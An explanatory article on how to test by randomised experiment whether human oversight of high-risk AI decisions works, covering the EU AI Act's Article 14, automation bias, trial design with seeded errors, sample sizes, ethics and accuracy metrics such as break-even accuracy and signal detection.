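# Testing by experiment whether human oversight of high-risk AI decisions works

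## What is human oversight of a high-risk AI decision, and how can it fail?

Human oversight of AI means that a person can review, correct or reject what an AI system recommends or decides. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use it to catch AI errors that could do serious harm. In a typical case, someone applies for a mortgage, a scoring system reads the applicant's income and payment history, and a loan officer sees a low score with a recommendation to refuse. The officer can read the file, call the applicant and approve the loan anyway. The bank relies on the officer to notice when the score rests on a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to another person of the same name, and to accept the score when it is sound.

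The officer here is the overseer, who reviews the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. An overseer has to reject bad recommendations and accept good ones, and someone who does one well may not do the other well.

### Which decisions count as high-risk

The mortgage score is a high-risk system under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act reserves this label for systems that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify because it is a product, or part of a product, that an outside body must assess under product safety law before sale, such as a medical device. It can also qualify because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement,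 migration and border control, and justice and elections. The listed uses include filtering job applications, deciding who gets into a university, pricing life insurance, ranking emergency calls by urgency, estimating whether a person will reoffend, and helping a judge to interpret facts and law.

The entries cover only some uses within each area. For example, they include credit scoring of individuals but not the detection of financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for one of the eight areas. It classes a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. A system that only flags suspicious sickness-benefit claims for a human to investigate is also high-risk, because the flag itself can delay or suspend a payment. Software that only translates a claimant's application is not, because translation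 is a narrow procedural task.

Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not prevent an AI system from being classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Once a system is classified as high-risk, the law requires human oversight of it.

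### What the law requires of oversight

Article 14 of the Act sets out that duty. It will bind Annex III systems from December 2027. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a form that enables overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

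- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

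For the loan officer, this might mean knowing that the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and being free to lend despite a low score. The stop button matters more for a moving machine. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum work.

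Every item on the list describes what an overseer must be in a position to do. Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch, so a bank could arguably satisfy every item even if its officers caught none. Other definitions are based on results. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

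Overseers can also have the formal power to override a system but hold back from using it. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or feel unqualified to contradict it. Sometimes overseers lack even the formal power. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

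### Deciding with advice and watching a system run

The mortgage officer decides before anything happens to the applicant, but other overseers watch a system that acts by itself and step in only if something goes wrong. One night in 2018, a self-driving car in the United States struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. According to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is too late for anyone to take over. Only an operator who was already watching the road could have provided useful oversight, and attention can drift during 20 uneventful minutes.

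Gaube and colleagues intend their definition of oversight to cover both fast and deliberative work. They also separate oversight of single outputs from slower forms. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is overseeing in real time. A designer who notices over many cases that the system's accuracy is slipping, and retrains it, is doing what they call systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who can order the retraining adds another layer. Some faults show up only at these slower levels. A loan officer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice that the score treats one group of applicants worse than another. The loan officer's task, deciding each case separately with the AI's advice in view, is the easiest of these forms of oversight to test, because a researcher can give many people the same cases and compare their decisions.

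### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An overseer over-relies on an AI system by accepting a wrong recommendation and under-relies on it by rejecting a right one. Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, though public discussion tends to focus on the latter. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, gives the example of an imaginary medical system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly. The doctors who check it would be right about 80% of the time. Suppose the doctors always follow their own judgement, and their mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. Out of 100 patients, they would correct eight of DocBot's ten errors but replace 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, leaving 80 correct diagnoses instead of 90. To do better than DocBot alone, the doctors must be able to tell which of its diagnoses are wrong, and knowing medicine fairly well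 does not guarantee that.

Psychologists named the two tendencies behind these failures well before the current generation of AI. The first, automation bias, was named in research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Aviation Today (2000) reported on *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, a study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight simulated flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. In the aided group, an on-screen message announced each event and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges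 and map were always right.

The aid was designed to fail 12 times. On six events it gave no message, and the aided students missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. On another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed the recommendation 3.92 times out of six on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. The second result has no comparison group, since students without an aid had no bad advice to follow, but the rate is high for people who knew which source to trust.

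The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the many events where it worked. So a system can improve the average decision and still leave people worse at catching its failures. The students also underestimated the aid, which announced 94% of events when they put the figure at about 81%, but they followed it anyway. This is a problem for the provision in Article 14 about keeping overseers aware of automation bias. Awareness may well help, but a warning and plenty of scepticism did not stop these students from relying on the aid too much.

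Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this line of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced the problem to attention. People check the automated part less when they have several things to do. The review found this effect in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

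Both sets of participants knew that the machine was fallible, but they reacted in opposite ways, plausibly because their tasks differed. Skitka's students had a joystick in one hand and several displays to watch, so following the message saved effort. The forecasters had nothing else to attend to and were deliberately choosing whom to trust. A loan officer may be in the first situation at the end of a busy afternoon and in the second on the morning after a bad score has embarrassed the branch, so a bank cannot assume that either tendency is a fixed trait of its staff.

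### Why override rates do not settle the question

Most organisations with an AI adviser already hold some data on oversight, because their software records how often staff depart from its recommendations. A low override rate could mean that staff are rubber-stamping the recommendations, or that they check them carefully and usually find them right. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but the officers could also have checked every case with care and agreed with the tool because it was usually right.

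Take two invented banks, each with the same entry in its log: 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, and 30 overrides.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations from the AI | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrode | 25 | 10 |
| Right recommendations that officers overrode | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 160 |

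Review at Bank A cuts errors from 30 to 10, while review by officers at Bank B adds ten errors. Only the first row appears in the log. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since it can come from alert staff correcting a poor system or from stubborn staff ignoring a good one.

Decision logs can't show how the AI's advice affected a loan officer's decisions, because they don't record what the officer would have decided without it. Knowing which recommendations were right would not solve this problem. If an officer approved a bad loan that the AI had recommended, the officer may have deferred to the AI, or may have read the file closely and made the same mistake independently. AI systems often go wrong on cases that are hard for people too, so officers will tend to do worse where the AI is wrong even if they never look at its advice. In lending, it is also often impossible to find out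 which recommendations were right, because an applicant whom the bank refused never gets the chance to repay or default.

A randomised experiment supplies the missing comparison. Two hundred loan officers might judge the same set of old applications, with half of the officers, chosen at random, seeing the AI's score. Because chance alone decided who saw the score, the two groups will on average be equally experienced, cautious and tired, and alike even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If their decisions then differ by more than luck would explain, the score caused the difference. Comparing branches that bought the system with branches that did not would be less reliable, because the branches that bought it might be busier or have riskier customers.

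Researchers can also randomly assign whether the AI's recommendation is right or wrong. If some officers receive an application with a right recommendation and others receive the same application with a wrong one, the case is equally hard for both groups, so any difference between their decisions comes from the recommendation. This distinguishes deference to the AI from officers' own honest errors, a distinction that can't be made from the bank's log. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that EU law require randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems.

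## How is an experiment on human oversight designed?

In a typical experiment on human oversight, researchers recruit people who could plausibly do the overseer's job, give them cases to decide, show them an AI's recommendations under some conditions and not others, and score the decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 such trials published since January 2023. Over half were medical, and three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases instead of live work. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28.

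### What the experimenter varies

Most trials vary whether people see the AI's advice. This measures the overall effect of introducing the system, including both its good and bad advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, average performance mostly reflects how well people accept good advice, and it can rise even if they miss the AI's mistakes, as it did in Skitka's flight simulator.

To test whether overseers catch mistakes, researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong. In *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered such a trial with doctors in Pakistan. Every doctor would diagnose the same six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group would get the recommendations unaltered, and the other would get recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

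Experiments can also vary when participants see the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays and saw the AI's findings either at the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. So an experiment that makes everyone answer first will tend to find less over-reliance, and more under-reliance, than one that shows the advice immediately.

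To test whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine, researchers usually keep the advice identical and change only the label, because real AI and human advisers also differ in what they recommend. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from an earlier experiment of this kind, in which laypeople revised their estimates by similar amounts under both labels. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites another, in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI but relied on it just as much. Overseers' opinions of a system are therefore a poor substitute for a record of how they use it.

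Finally, researchers can vary the help that overseers get, such as an explanation of the score, a training session or more information about the case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI had no access to the clinical histories, so the design could show whether its advice helped doctors more or less when they also had the history.

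### Why some decisions must be made without advice

The trial in Pakistan had no human-alone arm, meaning a group that decides without AI advice, so it can't show whether the advice helped or harmed doctors compared with working alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that, among 44 doctors, those who received some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received unaltered ones. Wrong advice clearly led to worse decisions than right advice. But if the doctors would have scored 73% alone, the flawed set did no harm overall and the unaltered set helped a lot. If they would have scored 85% alone, the unaltered set didn't help and the flawed set did harm.

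A human-alone arm also shows how often people make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but in a random selection the doctor could not see its suggestions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of cases where it was hidden and 55.8% where it was visible, after statistical adjustment. Without the human-alone arm, all 55.8% would have looked like deference to the AI, although more than two thirds of it would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the trial was small (p = 0.09).

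*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) defines over-reliance using this comparison. Its reviewers checked requirements for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who never responded to a claim. A case counts as over-reliance only if reviewers with the AI followed a wrong recommendation and reviewers without it got the same requirement right.

An experiment usually doesn't need a separate group to measure the AI-alone baseline, which is how well decisions would turn out if people carried out every recommendation unchanged. Researchers can score the recommendations directly. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this even for live bail decisions in a Wisconsin court, though they could only calculate a range because nobody knows what a defendant who had to post cash bail would have done without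 that condition.

### Asking for a judgement before and after the advice

Researchers can ask each person to decide twice instead of using a separate group for comparison. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. Participants make an initial prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Each person serves as their own baseline, so differences in skill between people matter less and a smaller sample is enough.

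This design also shows how many answers improved and how many got worse, whereas comparing two separate groups would show only the net change. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, before and after showing them an AI's answer with its sources. Out of 736 pairs of answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

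Giving an initial answer may, however, change how people use the advice, as it did for the veterinary radiologists. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that showing the advice together with the question gives participants less reason to engage with the problem, which can inflate over-reliance. Since either order can affect how people behave, it makes sense to use the same order as the workplace. If the bank's software displays the score as soon as an officer opens the file, the experiment should too.

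People may also improve simply by looking at the case again. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic doctors on the same 40 cases twice in one day, first without AI help and then with it. The researchers list this as a limitation. A control group that took a second look without advice would show how much of the gain came from the AI, but many studies do not include one. Wang and Baiocchi found 21 studies that relied on a before-and-after comparison with no randomisation.

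Another option is a crossover, in which each person decides some cases with advice and some without, in random order. Agarwal and colleagues compared three designs in one project. Some radiologists assessed 15 new patients under each of the four conditions. Others assessed the same 60 patients under every condition, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. A third group assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers found no evidence that order affected the quality of the diagnoses. In the second design, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Two weeks was apparently long enough to forget a prediction about a chest X-ray, but people might remember an unusual mortgage file for longer.

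### Assigning people, cases or whole offices

Researchers also have to decide what to assign at random. Of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 69% assigned people, 19% assigned individual decisions and 4% assigned groups, such as whole offices. Assigning decisions makes efficient use of overseers, because each one makes decisions both with and without advice. In the Wisconsin trial, for example, a single judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones.

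The weakness of this approach is that advice in one case may affect decisions in the next, which is called spillover. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe three ways this could happen. Judges may pay more attention to advice that they see more often. They may stop responding once the system has flagged more people as high-risk than they can handle. And if they learn how cases turned out, they may follow the system less after seeing it make mistakes.

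Even a simple version of the first mechanism can ruin a trial. If a judge ignores the advice unless it comes with more than 60% of cases, a trial that shows it in half the cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow it every time if the court adopted the system for all cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) looked for spillover in 1,891 decisions from the Wisconsin court and found no significant sign of it (p = 0.71). The test may have been too weak to detect it, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Wang and Baiocchi. It also could not show what would happen if the judge saw the score in every case, because the judge saw it in only some. Economists deal with similar problems by varying the share of people treated from place to place. In an oversight trial, some judges might see advice in a quarter of their cases and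 others in three quarters.

Assigning people instead of cases avoids mixing the two conditions in one person's work, but it doesn't show how behaviour changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of advice at any point in a trial into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference advice makes to someone who has never had it before. The habituation effect is the further difference from having had it in all earlier cases. Suppose a score raises loan officers' accuracy by six points when they first use it, but months of use make them careless, which lowers it by eight points. The total effect is then a loss of two points, but a one-afternoon experiment would show a gain of about six.

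Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring both parts by giving some people AI advice throughout, giving others none, and having further groups start or stop receiving it at randomly chosen times. Researchers can also compare the people who stop with those who never had advice, to see whether relying on the AI has eroded their skill. This design needs a larger sample. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined how the effect changed with exposure or whether it persisted after the advice stopped.

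Colleagues can also influence one another. If half of a branch's loan officers see the score, they may discuss it with the other half. Cusacovich and colleagues limited this risk by accepting no more than one doctor per clinic. A bank could instead assign whole branches to see the score or not, but it would need many branches, because 20 branches with ten officers each provide much less information than 200 unconnected officers.

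### Where the cases and the right answers come from

To score a decision, researchers need the ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. Archived cases can supply it only when their outcomes are known, and a bank's archive has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

The correct answer can also be hard to establish in medicine. Agarwal and colleagues drew their cases from 324 old patient records but could not rely on later test results, because most of the chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors tend to order follow-up tests only when a radiologist has suspected something. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each condition, averaged the estimates and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. They call the result a diagnostic standard rather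 than the truth. If a participant notices something the panel missed, the experiment will count a good decision as an error. To guard against this, the researchers repeated their analysis with other versions of the standard and with only the cases where it was unambiguous.

The writer of an invented case, usually called a vignette, can settle the right answer in advance. Cusacovich and colleagues chose 40 vignettes from a published library, which seven primary care doctors had checked, and had a language model play each patient. They chose difficult cases as a stress test, so their accuracy figures do not represent ordinary clinical practice. Vignettes can also leave out part of the job. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors on breast-imaging cases with the findings written out, and the researchers caution against applying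 the results to the reading of real images. A doctor who reads a description of a lump has to take it as given and cannot use the scan to dispute the AI's account of it.

### Seeded errors and sample size

A good AI system rarely makes mistakes, which makes it hard to study how people respond to them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the prediction shown to pathologists was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Chanda and colleagues had 736 pairs of answers, but only 48 in which a physician started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. The physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of those cases, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 51.0% to 78.4%.

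The same thing would happen to the bank. Suppose that its AI errs in 2% of cases, and that 200 officers see 50 cases each. Out of 10,000 recommendations, only 200 are wrong. If the officers catch half of these, the 95% margin of error on their detection rate is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about seven percentage points either way. Researchers can get more data from the same officers by seeding errors, which means putting wrong recommendations among the cases on purpose. With errors in 20% of cases, each officer sees ten, and the experiment yields 2,000 observations of how people respond to wrong advice.

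These 2,000 observations are worth less than 2,000 independent ones, because a careful officer will tend to catch most of the ten and a careless one will tend to miss most of them. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 0 if one person's responses are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always responds in the same way. They then divide the number of observations by the design effect:

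design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each officer sees. With ten per officer and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 2,000 observations are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones and the margin shrinks to about three points. At the original 2% error rate, each officer sees one wrong recommendation on average, so clustering makes little difference.

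| Design | Wrong recommendations seen | Per officer | Design effect | Effective number | Margin at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 officers, 50 cases each, 2% wrong | 200 | 1 | about 1 | about 200 | ±7 points |
| 200 officers, 50 cases each, 20% wrong | 2,000 | 10 | 1.9 | about 1,050 | ±3 points |
| 50 officers, 200 cases each, 20% wrong | 2,000 | 40 | 4.9 | about 410 | ±5 points |

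The last row shows why recruiting more people usually helps more than giving the same people extra cases. Comparisons between groups need even larger samples. If half of the 200 officers receive an explanation with each score, and each group catches about half of the seeded errors, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about six percentage points. The formula also ignores differences between the errors. If all 200 officers see the same ten wrong scores, the researchers learn a lot about the officers but much less about how they would handle other kinds of mistake.

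A seeded error must be one that a competent overseer could catch from the information provided, but not so absurd that everyone would catch it. Researchers can collect cases that the real system got wrong and include more of them than usual. These mistakes are authentic, but the cases may be unusually hard. Researchers can also change the recommendation by hand, as Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did with an AI's verdicts on heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. This lets researchers show the same case with right and wrong advice, but they may invent mistakes that the system would never make.

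Frequent errors can also make overseers wary, so they may behave differently when errors are rare. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues tried to establish trust before testing it. They gave radiologists ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, then 40 with 12 wrong suggestions. The trial in Pakistan, where half of the recommendations given to the treatment group were flawed, presented the cases in random order.

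### Incentives, preregistration and blinding

Participants in an experiment usually lose nothing by making a bad decision, whereas a loan officer who approves a bad loan may have to answer for it. Researchers often try to make up for this by paying for accuracy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* offered bonuses for correct answers both before and after the advice, so participants had a reason to take the initial answer seriously. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance of a $120 bonus, and the chance rose with their accuracy. Money can encourage effort, but it does not reproduce the fear of blame that may stop an overseer on the job from contradicting a system.

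Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. It is especially useful here because researchers can score oversight in many ways, and a company testing its own product could otherwise pick the most flattering score afterwards. Akhtar and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, a planned sample of 25 doctors per group, and the smallest difference they expected to detect, eight percentage points. Cusacovich and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, considered registration inapplicable to a simulation but published their protocol, data and code.

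Researchers can hide from overseers which recommendations are wrong, and they can blind the people who grade the answers, but they cannot hide from overseers whether advice is visible. In the Spanish simulation, three family doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing whether the AI's suggestions had been visible. Blinding graders matters most when grading requires judgement, since a grader who knew that a doctor had used the AI might read a vague diagnosis more generously. In a live trial, the advice must affect outcomes only through the overseer's decision. If defendants learned their risk scores and changed their behaviour, the trial would no longer measure the effect of the judge's decisions alone.

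### The ethics of giving wrong advice

Researchers who seed errors have to mislead participants to some extent, because they can't test whether overseers detect errors if the overseers already know which recommendations are wrong. They can still ask for consent and explain that the AI may make mistakes before the experiment begins. Schlicker and colleagues went further than withholding the answers. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in stages until every recommendation was wrong. A medical ethics board approved the study, the participants gave informed consent, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards.

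Debriefing means explaining to participants after the experiment what really happened, which corrects false beliefs they might take back to work. The radiologists in the mammogram study believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated. Without an explanation, they might have distrusted a real product because of mistakes the researchers had invented, or doubted their own competence after following bad advice.

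Consent from overseers does not cover the people whom their decisions affect. If a bank seeded errors into 20% of 1,000 live applications and its officers caught half of them, 100 applicants would get the wrong decision because of the experiment. Archived applications and simulated patients avoid this harm, because officers cannot change decisions that the bank made long ago and the patients do not exist. A bank could also slip fictitious applications into its officers' normal queue, provided no money could be paid out on them, but altering a real person's score would be much harder to defend. Live trials can instead randomise whether overseers see the system's genuine advice, as the Wisconsin court did, and wait for the system's mistakes to occur naturally.

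## What results would show that oversight works?

To score an experiment on oversight, researchers first count the right recommendations that overseers accepted, the right ones they rejected, the wrong ones they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Suppose a bank's loan officers review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI, 900 of which are right. The officers reject 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones.

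| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 (right decision) | 45 (mistaken override) | 900 |
| AI wrong | 60 (over-reliance) | 40 (correct override) | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The over-reliance rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The officers correct 40 errors but introduce 45, so they make 855 + 40 = 895 right decisions, and their review lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%. A 40% detection rate is realistic, because participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation.

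Researchers need all four counts because overseers can reach the same accuracy in opposite ways. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works out as follows for an AI that is right in 70 of 100 cases. Some overseers accept only 30 recommendations, all of them right. They catch all 30 errors but also reject 40 right answers. Others accept 90 recommendations and reject ten right ones, so they catch none of the 30 errors. Both groups make 60 right decisions, but the first needs a reason to accept more recommendations and the second needs to learn to recognize errors.

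When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. But a doctor choosing among 20 diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so the table needs an extra column for this outcome. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, therefore suggest testing whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

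### Beating the AI and beating the human

Schlicker and colleagues propose two benchmarks for oversight. The human and AI together should do better than the AI alone and no worse than the human alone. The researchers would count meeting either benchmark as success, but an arrangement can meet one and fail the other.

Suppose the loan officers would decide 86% of the applications correctly without the AI. With it, they decide 89.5% correctly, which is better than they would do alone but worse than the AI would do alone. If the AI were right in only 800 of the 1,000 cases, and the officers still rejected 40% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones, they would correct 80 errors and introduce 40. Accuracy would rise from the AI's 80% to 84%, which is still below the 86% the officers would reach without it.

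In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with the failing heart-sound system, doctors who used the AI averaged 81.5% accuracy while the AI was right 90% of the time. When its accuracy dropped to 60% and below, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors judging the same sounds unaided. In the final block, every AI recommendation was wrong, and the doctors who used it averaged 58.3%.

Which benchmark matters more depends on what the bank would do otherwise. If it would let the AI decide alone, the officers have to improve on the AI's results to justify the cost of employing them. If it would go back to officers working without the AI, a result below the human-alone baseline is a reason to withdraw the AI. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for the most demanding form of oversight, in which human and AI together do better than either alone. Many published experiments fall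 short of synergy because the human makes the AI's results worse.

The difference also has to be too large to be explained by chance. If each of the 85 overrides were as likely to help as to hurt, the net effect would fall within about 18 decisions of zero in 95% of experiments (1.96 × √85). A net loss of five is therefore weak evidence of harm. With the less accurate AI, the officers make 120 overrides for a net gain of 40 decisions, well outside the corresponding range of about 21 either side of zero. Both ranges should be wider when each officer decides many cases.

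### The break-even accuracy

The same officers help one AI and harm another, so there must be a level of accuracy at which they make no difference. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject *h*, and the share of right ones that they reject *f*. Then

change in accuracy = *h*(1 − *a*) − *fa*

which is zero when

*a* = *h* / (*h* + *f*) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 88.9%

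These officers improve decisions when the AI is less accurate than this and make them worse when it is more accurate, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. If the AI is right 99% of the time, officers who catch 40% of its errors improve decisions only if they reject fewer than about four in every thousand of its correct recommendations.

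The formula assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same when the AI changes. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can react to an AI's accuracy by following it more or less. So a bank that upgrades its AI would have to measure both rates again.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In dispensing medicines, by contrast, a false alarm may cause only a minor disruption, while a missed error can give a patient the wrong pill, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs *k* times as much as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy becomes

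*a* = *kh* / (*kh* + *f*)

Suppose a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer. When the AI recommends approval, an officer who wrongly accepts it makes a bad loan and one who wrongly rejects it loses a good customer, so *k* is 5 and the break-even point rises to 97.6%. When the AI recommends refusal, the costs are reversed, so *k* is 1/5 and the break-even point falls to 61.5%. If the AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds of recommendation, the bank gains from having officers review approvals and loses from having them review refusals, a difference that an average over all 1,000 cases would hide.

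These are the bank's costs, and a creditworthy applicant who is refused a mortgage might weigh the two errors differently. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that correcting too much may fit the purpose of oversight, reducing risks from AI, better than correcting too little. They also warn that systematic overcorrection could create a new bias against AI outputs. An experimenter should choose *k* before seeing the results, because a large enough value can make almost any amount of overriding look worthwhile.

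### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to reject

Officers can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them, or just by rejecting more of the AI's outputs, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to oversight, with the AI's error as the signal. They distinguish sensitivity, or how well people can detect errors, from response bias, or how readily people report an error from the same evidence.

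In the standard model, every recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. The overseer rejects whatever looks more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the rejection rates:

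*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) = −0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.39

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] ≈ 0.95

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. A *d′* of zero means that the officers cannot tell good advice from bad. A positive *c* means that they are reluctant to reject advice, and a negative *c* means that they are quick to reject it.

The model can predict what would happen if the officers changed their threshold without getting any better at spotting errors:

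| Criterion | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Accuracy with 90% AI | Accuracy with 80% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 0.95 (as in the example) | 40% | 5% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| 1.58 | 19% | 1% | 90.9% | 82.9% |

The officers have enough skill to improve on the 90% AI, but they would have to save their overrides for the most suspicious cases and let more errors through. A campaign telling them to be more sceptical could push them towards the top row, where they catch three quarters of the errors and do far worse overall. The best criterion is

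*c* = ln[*a* / (*k*(1 − *a*))] / *d′*

which, with equal costs, is 1.58 for the 90% AI and about 1.00 for the 80% AI. The officers' actual criterion of 0.95 is nearly ideal for the weaker system and too low for the stronger one.

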